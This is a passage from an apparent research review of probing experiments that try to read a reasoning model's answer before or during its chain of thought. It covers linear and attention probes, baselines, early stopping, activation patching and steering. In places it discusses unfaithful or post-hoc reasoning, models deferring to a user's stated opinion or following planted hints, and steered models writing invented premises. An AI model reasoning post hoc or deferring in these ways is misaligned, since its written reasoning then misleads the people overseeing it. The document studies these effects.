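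Kudo, Aoki and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each token position and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others. They counted a value as available once the best layer's probe exceeded 90% accuracy. In their preprint, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), they concluded that models solve single-step subproblems before they start to reason and multi-step ones while they reason. In the published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), they concluded that models compute even the sub-answers while they write.

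The probes' best accuracy before the reasoning, in Qwen2.5-7B, changed a great deal between the two versions:

| Value | 2024 preprint | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| B, which needs one step | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A, which needs two steps | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| C, which the answer does not need | 99.1% | 43.7% |

The figures for C come from a version of the problem with an extra equation, such as C = 4 + 5.

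The drop is most likely due to a stricter test. In the 2026 version, an expression such as 2 + 3 that appeared in a probe's training problems never appeared in its test problems. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so without this rule, 10,000 training problems would include almost all of them many times. A probe could then learn to label activations containing 2 + 3 as 5, even if the model had not yet done the addition.

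The newer figures are still consistent with some early computation. Probes scored exactly 17.8% for A in five of the nine models, which is probably the accuracy from always choosing the most common digit. Accuracy for B ranged from 29% to 67%, so the probes could read some information about its value in every model before the reasoning began. During the reasoning, they could read both values almost perfectly, and their accuracy rose a few tokens before each result appeared in the text.

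Kudo and colleagues also interpreted the results for the unneeded value C in opposite ways. In the preprint, they suggested that the model computes every variable first and then ignores those it does not need. In the 2026 version, they suggested that it avoids computing unnecessary values. But in that version, the probes read C before the reasoning began about as well as they read B in the same problems (44% for C and 48% for B). The results for B and C differed mainly during the reasoning, when the model worked out B and never mentioned C.

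In both versions, the researchers also tested whether the early state affects the final answer. In the preprint, they took a problem containing B = 2 + 4 and replaced the activations at the last number and the token after it with those from a problem containing B = 2 + 3. The final answer always changed to match the other problem when the model wrote its own reasoning, but never changed when the researchers supplied the original reasoning. The early state therefore influenced the answer only through the written steps. The model need not have solved B in advance to produce this result, because the replaced activations included those of the number itself, and the model may have read a 3 where the prompt had a 4.

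In the 2026 version, Kudo and colleagues kept the text fixed and replaced activations one equation at a time. Replacing activations in the reasoning, especially in the most recent steps, often changed the final answer, while replacing them in the prompt had little effect. They take this as evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning, at least in arithmetic like this. They did not test whether the early state shapes what the model writes, which they treat as a separate question.

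### Stopping the reasoning early

If an answer has already settled, a system could save time and money by stopping there. Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace once the attention probe passed a confidence threshold, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On the project page, they report these results:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, relative to the full trace |
|---|---|---|
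| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The abstract of the conference version reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux but doesn't state a threshold. Its main text reports 68% at a threshold of 95% confidence, which agrees with the project page, so 68% is the better supported figure. The apparent gain for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond is about one question in a test set of 157.

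Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token of each sentence to predict whether the forced answer had already stopped changing. Unlike Boppana and colleagues' linear probe, it did not have to identify the answer. Using one probe for all tasks to stop Qwen3-4B's reasoning early saved 533 tokens per multiple-choice question and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. Stopping at random points saved about as many tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

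On maths problems, the same probe saved 502 tokens while lowering accuracy by 1.3 points, but the loss grew quickly as it saved more. In the detailed results, accuracy fell by 8 points at 861 tokens saved and by 19 at 1,048, although Datta and colleagues put the loss at roughly 4 points for 1,000 tokens in the main text. Stopping the reasoning at random places saved 952 tokens but lowered accuracy by 22 points, while a probe trained only on maths problems saved 1,064 tokens with a loss of 9 points. Removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on maths problems.

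### Why an unchanged answer does not make the reasoning idle

Datta and colleagues describe the text after the last change of answer as redundant, but they can identify the last change only because they have the rest of the trace. In the Python example, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence would have returned option B. Up to step 37, that trace resembled the one about the "New World Order". In both, the probe's confidence was high while the model was still going over the options, but the later reasoning changed the answer in only one of them.

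Checking a result usually leaves it unchanged. If a model checks its work on 100 questions and finds a mistake in five, the forced answer stays the same on the other 95, and those checks look unnecessary afterwards. But removing all 100 checks would leave the five mistakes uncorrected. The loss of accuracy from early stopping is therefore a better guide to what the remaining reasoning does than the number of tokens after the answer last changed.

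More reasoning can also make an answer worse. Ballon and colleagues found that for 7% to 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions, the answer forced before any reasoning was correct, but the answer after the full trace was wrong. Such reasoning affects the answer just as much as reasoning that corrects a mistake.

A series of letters also doesn't show changes in probability. In the invented Mbappé series, the forced answer is B from the third sentence on, but its probability rises from 0.62 to 0.97. A model that sampled its answer from these probabilities would choose A in 38% of runs after three sentences and in 3% after eight. Ballon and colleagues found that the probability of the eventual answer generally rose throughout the trace, whether that answer was right or wrong.

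They also compared forced answers with answers given after further reasoning. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong forced answer on GPQA-Diamond and gave them to another, usually stronger model. Given 80% of the trace, the second model was right in 16% to 25% of cases when it had to answer at once, and in 26% to 50% when it could keep reasoning. So even late in a trace, a forced answer can be wrong when further reasoning would have corrected it. But the second model may be better than the first at finding mistakes, so these figures do not measure how often a model would correct itself.

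Researchers could measure how often the remaining reasoning changes the answer by having the original model generate many continuations from the same point where the reasoning was cut off. If 48 of 50 continuations end in B and two end in A, the remaining reasoning changes the outcome in some runs, even though a single trace would most likely show B to the end.

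## Controls on what a successful probe reads

Suppose a probe reads the activations at the end of the Mbappé prompt and correctly predicts that the model will answer B. The model may already favour B at that point. But if the model tends to answer "plausible" whenever a sentence names a famous athlete, a probe that detected only the athlete's fame would make the same prediction.

Activations contain many kinds of information besides a possible early answer, and a probe will use whatever helps it predict its labels. Testing the probe on new questions doesn't solve this, because a shortcut can work on new questions too. Each alternative needs its own control:

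| What the probe may be reading | Control |
|---|---|
| Words or topics in the question | Train a classifier on the text alone and compare |
| The question's difficulty | Compare questions of equal difficulty, or several runs of one question |
| The correct answer | Check which answer the probe gives when the model is wrong |
| The model's chance of being right | Test whether the probe can tell A from B among answers that are all correct |
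| The word the model is about to write | Train a second probe at the same token to predict that word |

### Words in the prompt

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and asked it to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They trained a linear probe to predict the decision from the activations just before the reasoning. For comparison, they trained a classifier on only the words of the conversation. It used TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word appears in it and gives less weight to words that appear in most texts.

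The text classifier had an AUC of 0.631 and the probe 0.664, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The activations may therefore have contained no information about the decision beyond what word counts provide. Probes placed 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning did no better, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68. At the end of the reasoning, the AUC rose to 0.976.

Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. At the same point in the prompt, a linear probe predicted that version's decisions with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text classifier. A linear probe can therefore find a decision there when the model has to make one immediately, so the low early figures do not mean that linear probes cannot read this kind of decision at all. However, fine-tuning may have made the decision easier to read than a weak leaning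 would be.

The late figure of 0.976 needs a different baseline because the text classifier saw only the conversation, and the model may have written its decision by the end of the trace. A classifier trained on both the conversation and the trace would show how much of the increase comes from the text of the trace.

Mendi and Bent also had to control for a shortcut in their data. The examples where the assistant should speak came from constructed scenarios, while many of the examples where it should stay silent came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. When they compared examples only within the same type of scenario, the early signal fell close to the text baseline. They also chose the layer using only training data, because the layer that scores best on the test data, out of many, will look good partly by luck.

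The early result comes from 196 short, reconstructed contexts and may not generalize. On complete conversations, the early probe did somewhat better than the text classifier but much worse than a probe at the end of the reasoning.

Another probe, applied before the reasoning began, correctly identified which of five kinds of problem the conversation contained, such as a factual error or a missing definition, 51% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 29% of the time. The model apparently already represented something about the conversation at that point, but had not yet reached a decision that a probe could read.

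### Probes and word counts on unfamiliar questions

A probe that beats a text classifier on one dataset may lose to it on another. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several kinds of probe, TF-IDF classifiers and GPT-5.2 on nine tasks that involve analysing a reasoning trace. In one task, the prompt included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and each method had to detect whether this had influenced Qwen3-32B's answer. The researchers gave the methods moral dilemmas to learn from, then tested them on new dilemmas and on everyday physical problems, such as removing marker pen from furniture.

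The scores below multiply the share of influenced traces that a method identified by the share of uninfluenced ones, so guessing gives 0.25:

| Method | Moral dilemmas | Physical problems |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2, without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |

The attention probe did slightly worse than word counts on the dilemmas but much better on the physical problems, which suggests that it had learned something less tied to the vocabulary of the training questions. But there were only 20 physical problems, with many traces for each, so the 0.67 is less certain than it would be if every trace came from a different problem.

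The result reversed when the methods had to detect whether the model was deferring to an opinion the user had stated. A linear probe scored 0.81 on moral judgements, but on questions about sarcasm the probes fell to chance, and the TF-IDF classifier's score dropped the least. Part of the drop came from cutoffs that didn't suit the new questions, since the AUCs, which don't depend on a cutoff, fell less.

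Uncertainty is another possible shortcut in the opinion task. Ivanova and colleagues forced an answer after each sentence and measured how widely the model spread its probability over the options. This measure alone gave an AUC of 0.83 on the sarcasm questions, competitive with their best methods. A probe that seems to detect deference may therefore be detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes for hint-following have the same problem.

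The design of the hints can also reveal the label. In an earlier version of the professor task, some hints pointed to wrong answers, and monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model had answered correctly. Ivanova and colleagues then used only hints that pointed to the correct answer.

### Overlap between training and test data

Even a well-chosen baseline cannot help if the test data overlap with the training data. In the experiments by Kudo and colleagues, repeated sums probably inflated the probes' accuracy. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) shows that overlap can also lower accuracy. Its questions came in pairs, one version with a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory and one without. A random split often put one version in the training data and the other in the test data.

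The two versions were almost identical but had opposite labels, so a probe that matched a test question to its partner in the training set gave the wrong answer. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It rose to 56% when both versions were kept on the same side of the train-test split. The equivalent precaution for early answers is to keep all rewordings and runs of a question on the same side.

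### Difficulty

Many probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, and such a probe can score well by detecting only how difficult the question is. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) used 750 easy and 750 hard maths problems, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Probes that read the first four reasoning tokens predicted whether an answer would be correct with an average AUC of 0.84.

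A classifier that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would get most of the way there. About 72.6% of the correct answers were to easy problems, and 82.0% of the wrong answers were to hard ones. If we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, the chance that the classifier ranks them properly is 0.726 × 0.820, or 0.595. In another 35.5% of cases both come from the same group, and each of these ties counts as half:

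AUC from difficulty alone = 0.595 + 0.355 / 2 ≈ 0.77

Within each group, where the difficulty label can't help, the probes' AUC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so the early activations contained information beyond the label. But each group still covered two of the dataset's difficulty levels, so some of the remaining signal may also reflect difficulty. David compared the probes with a baseline that used the length of the trace so far and the model's uncertainty about the next token. That baseline's AUC was 0.59, which gives the probes a larger advantage than a comparison with the difficulty label would.

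Although the sample was balanced at the start, mostly hard problems remained at later points in the traces because the shorter traces had ended. The probes' overall performance gradually declined, but their accuracy within each group stayed nearly constant. David also limited traces to 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit. If unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probes may have partly predicted which problems would need more tokens than the limit allowed.

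A stricter control compares correct and incorrect runs of the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain a difference between them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied this control to models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Leaving difficulty out of the baseline made the probe's contribution look about three times as large. On a logic task, some of the signal remained with the question held fixed, but a classifier using the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.

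The effect within questions was not always clear. In a repeat of the test on one version of the model, the probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 57% of 102 pairs (uncertainty interval 46% to 67%). Researchers also cannot use the control at the end of the prompt, because every run of a question has the same activations there. They have to match different questions for difficulty instead.

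### The next candidate and the final answer

A trace that weighs several options usually names them. Just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it, so a probe that appears to read the final answer may only be reading the next word. Han and colleagues tested this on DecisionDepth, their synthetic task in which a model works through rules to choose among several named candidates. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random position, so no surface feature identifies the correct one.

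The researchers began with an ordinary probe for the final answer in Qwen3.5-4B. Its accuracy was 18%, no better than chance, sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the model named the answer and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. If the probe had been reading a settled decision, there would be no obvious reason for its accuracy to drop just after the model wrote the answer.

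Han and colleagues tested the two explanations at a point where they imply different results. They selected traces that named a wrong candidate before the right one and ended in the correct answer, then examined the token just before the first wrong candidate. They trained two probes of the same design at this token, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and the other to predict its final answer.

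The two probes have different chance levels. With five candidates, a guess at the final answer is right one time in five. The next candidate is never the right one, so a probe that had learned only to exclude the right one could guess among the other four. Han and colleagues subtracted each probe's chance level before comparing them:

gap = (next-candidate accuracy − chance) − (final-answer accuracy − chance)

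For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035, or about 0.70. The probes read the next candidate almost perfectly and the final answer hardly at all. The results for all three settings were:

| Model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.58 |
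| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.51 |

The logical deduction result is the weakest. Only 61 traces had a suitable token, so Han and colleagues used a larger set that included points after the model had named the right candidate.

These probes read the last layer, which might be biased towards the next word because it has to predict the next token. Probes at layers 20, 24 and 28 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers showed the same pattern. At layer 16, probes could read neither the next candidate nor the final answer.

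This confound mainly affects probes that read activations within the reasoning trace. Cox and colleagues probed at the end of a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, where the next word is seldom the name of an option.

A decoder may also recover words the model has already written near the probed token. Jo checked for this in the car wash experiment by grouping passages by the words within 25 tokens of the activations. When only "walk" appeared there, the decoder answered "walk" in 12 of 13 cases. Most passages (89 of 110) contained both "walk" and "drive", so Jo could not tell from this control which of the decoder's answers came from the surrounding text.

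### A case where the final answer is easier to read

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, which can draw on the whole trace so far, and tested it at every point where the next option letter in the text differed from the final answer.

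The researchers compared each probe's accuracy with that of always choosing the most common letter. At layer 22, the probe for the next letter beat this baseline by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 63. The final-answer probe still gained 40 points before the trace had mentioned any option letter. Copying the most recently mentioned letter gained only 18 points, so the probe was not simply repeating the text.

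The probe detected the model's own answer rather than which option was correct. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

The sizes of the two gains are harder to compare because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace, while the next letter keeps changing. A predictor that gave one letter per question, chosen with perfect hindsight, would be right about every final answer but only 58% of the next letters. The 40-point difference therefore does not mean the activations contained that much more information about the final answer.

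The cause of the reversal is unknown because the task, probe, positions and model all changed at once. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks with the same kind of probe. In an exploratory analysis, results from Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU, by 36 points at one layer. Earlier results from the same model on DecisionDepth showed the opposite order, so the reversal probably does not require a different model. But the DecisionDepth half of this comparison produced no valid results, so the effects of the other factors still cannot be separated.

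The difference in tasks may plausibly explain why the results differ. Qwen3-8B may recall many MMLU answers before it starts to reason, whereas it has to work through the rules to answer a DecisionDepth problem. This would fit the earlier evidence that answers settle sooner on recall questions, and it would mean that both results are correct for their own settings. Even on MMLU, though, a probe's success in reading the final answer does not show when the model could no longer switch to another one.

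### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

When a probe finds no early answer, the model may not have one, or the probe may be unable to read it. Han and colleagues tested their probe's sensitivity by planting a signal. They added the vector for the correct candidate to the activations on DecisionDepth and trained the final-answer probe again. For Qwen3.5-4B, the results were:

| Strength of the planted signal | Final-answer accuracy |
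|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| One thirtieth | 24.9% |
| One tenth | 31.7% |
| Full | 97.5% |

So the probe would probably have detected a natural signal as strong as the one-tenth dose, if the model stored its answer in the same form. It could have missed a weaker signal or one in a different form. On logical deduction, it missed even the planted signal at the one-tenth dose, with 17.7% accuracy against a chance level of 17.3%.

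A larger probe might read an answer that is encoded in a more complicated way. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million parameters, to predict the final answer from activations before the reasoning. As the probes grew, accuracy rose from 30% to 96% on the training problems but stayed between 16% and 19% on new problems, around the chance level of 18%. The larger probes had memorised their training data without learning anything that generalised. This makes it less likely that the smaller probes failed on these activations for lack of capacity, but Han and colleagues did not repeat the test at the points inside the reasoning trace.

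A probe can fail because its training fails. When Han and colleagues used the attention probe on DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of the 12 probes for the next candidate improved even on their training data. Their simpler probe had read the next candidate from the same model with 97% accuracy, although at different positions and with thinking switched off. A researcher who had tried only the attention probe might have concluded that the information was not there.

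Software errors can have the same effect. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a formatting step inserted the start-of-text marker twice, and a probe on Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.53. Correcting the error changed both the AUC and the choice of layer.

Interventions also need such a check. Han and colleagues pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards a different candidate answer just before the model wrote its answer, but the answer did not change in any of 400 cases. Since a working method should have changed at least some answers at that point, they drew no conclusion from their steering experiments.

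In a further, exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random point in the trace. The final answer changed in 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% without replacement. This fits the idea that the next name and the final answer are separate, but the model could also have recovered the answer from the prompt or the rest of the trace. They had no check showing that such a replacement could change a final answer.

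### Being right and having an answer

A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct does not identify the answer itself. If a model correctly answers B to the Mbappé question and A to the next one, a correctness probe should give both a high score, so the score does not distinguish A from B. The probe might be responding to a familiar topic, a calculation that went smoothly or a successful check.

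In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six reasoning models. They split each trace into passages that ended in a provisional answer, then used the activations at the end of each passage to predict whether that answer was right. The AUCs were mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for one model on competition maths.

The probes worked less well on a different kind of problem. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K word problems had an AUC of 0.82 on that set and 0.80 on harder maths, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles themselves reached only 0.67, so the puzzles were hard for a probe even with matching training data. But the drop also suggests that part of what the maths probe learned was specific to maths.

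The probe found some information about whether the provisional answer would be correct before the model wrote it. On one set of maths problems, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a passage, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. The model could have been doing well on a calculation it had not yet finished, so these early predictions are not evidence that it already had an answer.

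Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the probe to stop the reasoning once a provisional answer seemed reliable, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but do not use this information efficiently. The experiment shows that an outside program can use the information, but not whether the models use it at all.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for that missing evidence. They trained a very small model, with 3 million parameters, to solve a puzzle by combining six numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a special word whenever it abandoned one approach and went back. They trained it from scratch, so it could not have memorised answers from a public test set.

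The researchers could also label every step of the puzzle exactly, by whether the target was still reachable. Given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, multiplying 6 by 75 makes the target unreachable without going back. Multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, and subtracting 75 then solves the puzzle. The researchers could therefore probe for this label as well as for whether the final answer would be right. By the end of the trace, linear probes predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUC of about 0.94.

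Nwadike and colleagues then added correctness directions to the activations while the model worked. They took directions from the probes, from the difference between average activations in right and wrong cases, and from an optimisation that aimed to make correct answers more likely. Each condition compared the same 256 puzzles with and without the intervention. These were among the results for interventions on the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens:

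| Source of the direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

If the intervention had no overall effect in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 7 would arise by chance about a third of the time. Changing the layer, strength or position did not produce a consistent gain, and intervening more often mainly spoiled more answers. The interventions did change the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, so they were not simply too weak to have an effect.

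The intervention may have failed partly because a correctness direction does not contain the missing calculation. Making the activations look more like those of a successful run does not make the model multiply 10 by 50, and it could make the model less likely to go back when it should. These directions were therefore poor tools for improving answers, but the model might still use the same information in a way that adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce. A larger language model might also behave differently from one trained on a single puzzle.

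*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports a similar result for small recurrent puzzle solvers, which are not language models. Probes read features of the puzzles with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random directions. A direction that separates one answer from another is a more specific target, and Cox and colleagues changed models' final answers by steering along such directions.

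## Experiments that change the early answer inside the model

To find out whether the state a probe reads helps produce the final answer, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes. They can add a chosen vector to the activations (steering) or replace the activations with ones from another run.

### Adding a vector to the activations

The usual steering formula is:

new activation = old activation + α × w

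Here w is a direction, often the difference between the average activations for two answers, and α sets how far to move the activation along it. In the invented two-number model used earlier to explain probes, w was (2, −2), the direction from the average activation for "no" questions to the average for "yes" questions. Question 3 had the activation (8, 3) and led to "no". With α = 1, steering changes this to (10, 1), the activation of question 1, which led to "yes". With α = 5, steering gives (18, −7), which is unlike the activation for any of the other questions.

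A push that large may change the answer only because it disrupts the model. On a question with two options, a model reduced to guessing will change its answer half the time. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length as w and at right angles to it. In the example, adding (2, 2) turns (8, 3) into (10, 5), which is just as large a change but leaves x · w at 10. If random pushes change as many answers as pushes along w, the changed answers are not evidence about the early answer.

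A random direction is a fairly weak control, because activations have thousands of dimensions and most random directions probably have little to do with anything the model computes. A direction that separates two unrelated answers is a stronger control.

### Copying activations between runs

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard form of a transplant, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on an input it answers correctly (the clean run) and on a changed version it gets wrong (the corrupted run), then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. If the model now answers correctly, the copied activation carried information needed for the correct answer.

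Copied activations have a natural size because the model produced them, but they also carry information besides the early answer. If a researcher copies activations from a question about a basketball player into the Mbappé question, the answer may change because the copy replaced the information about which athlete the question names.

Researchers can check whether transplanted activations supply a particular answer by varying their source. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) used activations from the model's reasoning, activations from its reasoning on a different problem, and random numbers. If activations from a different problem work equally well, they are probably supplying something general about reasoning instead.

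It also helps to decide in advance which answer the transplant should produce. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts a change only when the model switches to that target answer. On a four-option question, a model reduced to guessing at random would change its original answer three quarters of the time but give the target answer only a quarter of the time.

Transplanting activations can have a large effect without revealing much about an early answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models judged worked solutions that had faulty reasoning but a correct answer. Replacing the answer token's activations with those of a wrong answer, at every layer at once, flipped more than half of the verdicts in every model. Editing the answer in the text had about the same effect, as expected, because later tokens can use an earlier token only through its activations.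 To test an early answer, researchers need a narrower edit that changes which answer the model favours but not the question it has read.

### Early answers in five models

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined probes, edited reasoning and steering on the same four tasks. It is the current version of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. The Anachronisms task includes a sentence about a man at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. In Logical Deduction, the model works out the order of three objects, and in Social Chemistry, it judges whether an action is acceptable. The Mbappé question comes from the fourth task, Sports Understanding.

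The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with reasoning, followed by the AUC of the best probe before the reasoning:

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical Deduction | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.1 → 77.2 (0.997) | 62.4 → 62.2 (0.688) | 78.6 → 81.2 (0.996) | 67.2 → 76.4 (0.924) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.4 → 87.8 (0.999) | 65.4 → 89.6 (0.878) | 89.8 → 88.6 (0.996) | 77.8 → 89.0 (0.956) |
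| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 77.6 → 67.2 (0.988) | 64.2 → 67.6 (0.707) | 85.8 → 85.4 (0.993) | 66.4 → 74.2 (0.808) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78.8 → 78.8 (0.996) | 72.4 → 83.2 (0.690) | 88.0 → 86.6 (0.998) | 69.8 → 81.0 (0.903) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 87.0 (1.000) | 78.4 → 88.6 (0.778) | 87.0 → 86.4 (0.998) | 79.6 → 87.0 (0.961) |

Reasoning hardly changed Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on Anachronisms, and the probe predicted the model's final answers almost perfectly. On Logical Deduction, reasoning raised its accuracy by 24 points, and the probe predicted its final answers less accurately. Cox and colleagues conclude that models work out the answers to the logic questions while they write.

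The Anachronisms probe detected the model's own answer, not just the correct one. Gemma 2 9B got 12% of these questions wrong even after reasoning. A probe that detected only the correct answer would mispredict the model's answer on those questions, which would limit its AUC to about 0.88 if the errors were evenly split between the two answers. The probe's actual AUC was 0.999.

Probes are weaker on tasks where reasoning helps more, but this pattern does not hold across models within Logical Deduction. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on that task and had the highest probe AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. This may be because a weaker model's answers are closer to guesses, which are hard to predict from any internal state.

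On Anachronisms, reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by 12 points, even though the probe could predict the model's final answers perfectly before the reasoning began. The model may have needed to write out its reasoning before it could use the information the probe read. Cox and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the solved examples in the prompt when they asked for an immediate answer, and that change alone may have lowered the model's score.

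### Removing or reversing the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct responses per model and task and edited the reasoning in two ways. In one test, they replaced it with an ellipsis and the phrase "So the best answer is:". In the other, GPT-5 made small changes, such as adding a negation, so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. These are the percentages of answers that changed, with removed reasoning first and misleading reasoning second:

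| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4 / 52 | 2 / 70 | 14 / 62 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 78 |
| Logical Deduction | 2 / 40 | 20 / 38 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 36 |
| Social Chemistry | 2 / 10 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 |
| Sports Understanding | 10 / 28 | 52 / 54 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 38 | 10 / 42 |

Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed few answers, except on Sports Understanding, where Gemma 2 9B kept only 48% of its correct answers, about what it would get by guessing. But when asked in the ordinary way for an immediate answer, it got 77.8% of the sports questions right. Even if those included every question it had got wrong with reasoning, it must still have kept at least 75% of the answers it had got right with reasoning. The ellipsis itself therefore probably caused much of the drop, as an unnatural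 prefill can.

Misleading reasoning changed 52% to 78% of answers on Anachronisms but only 10% to 38% on Social Chemistry, although the early answer was about equally easy to read on both tasks (AUC of at least 0.988).

In the main text, Cox and colleagues describe the models as highly robust to these edits, which doesn't fit the Anachronisms results. They give a better description in the appendix, where they say that the answers form before the reasoning but that contrary reasoning can override them.

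### Steering towards the opposite answer

Cox and colleagues steered the models on questions that the models had answered correctly. They pushed "yes" answers towards "no" and "no" answers towards "yes", using the probe's direction at the layer where the probe worked best. They added this steering vector at every token after the prompt and raised the steering strength, α, from 2 to 20 in steps of 2. Going by their formula, even the weakest push was twice the gap between the average "yes" and "no" activations.

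In the reported experiments, steering flipped answers in over 50% of cases and worked better than random directions of the same size on every task and in every model. Random directions also changed many answers, but the share levelled off near 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. The difference between steering and random directions was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mostly because random directions had less effect on these larger models.

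The control used random pushes on 50 questions per task. Unlike the other condition, it included some questions that the model had originally got wrong. Those answers are probably easier to change, so including them should make the control harder to beat.

Strong steering often left responses without a readable answer. Cox and colleagues omitted any setting with fewer than 20 readable answers and ended many of the tests before the steering strength reached α = 20. The flip rates at high strengths therefore cover only responses with a readable answer.

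### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

When steering flips a model's answer, the reasoning the model writes may offer a clue to how the flip happened. For example, a model steered to call the Mbappé sentence implausible might write that Mbappé is a basketball player, which would support the new answer if it were true. Or it might correctly write that he plays football and that going in studs up is a football tackle, but still conclude that the sentence is implausible.

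Cox and colleagues call an invented premise "confabulation", an unsupported conclusion "non-entailment", and the two together "hallucination". They used GPT-5-mini to classify the traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer, based on whether each trace contained a false statement and whether its conclusion followed.

In one confabulated trace, Qwen 2.5 1.5B treated "telling on people" as whistleblowing and so called it appropriate. In one case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B repeated the given fact that limes were the cheapest fruit, but then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

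To check the classifier's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it sort 200 randomly chosen traces a second time:

| Type of trace | First classification | Second classification |
|---|---|---|
| False premise, conclusion follows (confabulation) | 47 | 41 |
| True premises, conclusion does not follow (non-entailment) | 40 | 35 |
| Both faults (hallucination) | 108 | 122 |
| Neither fault | 5 | 2 |

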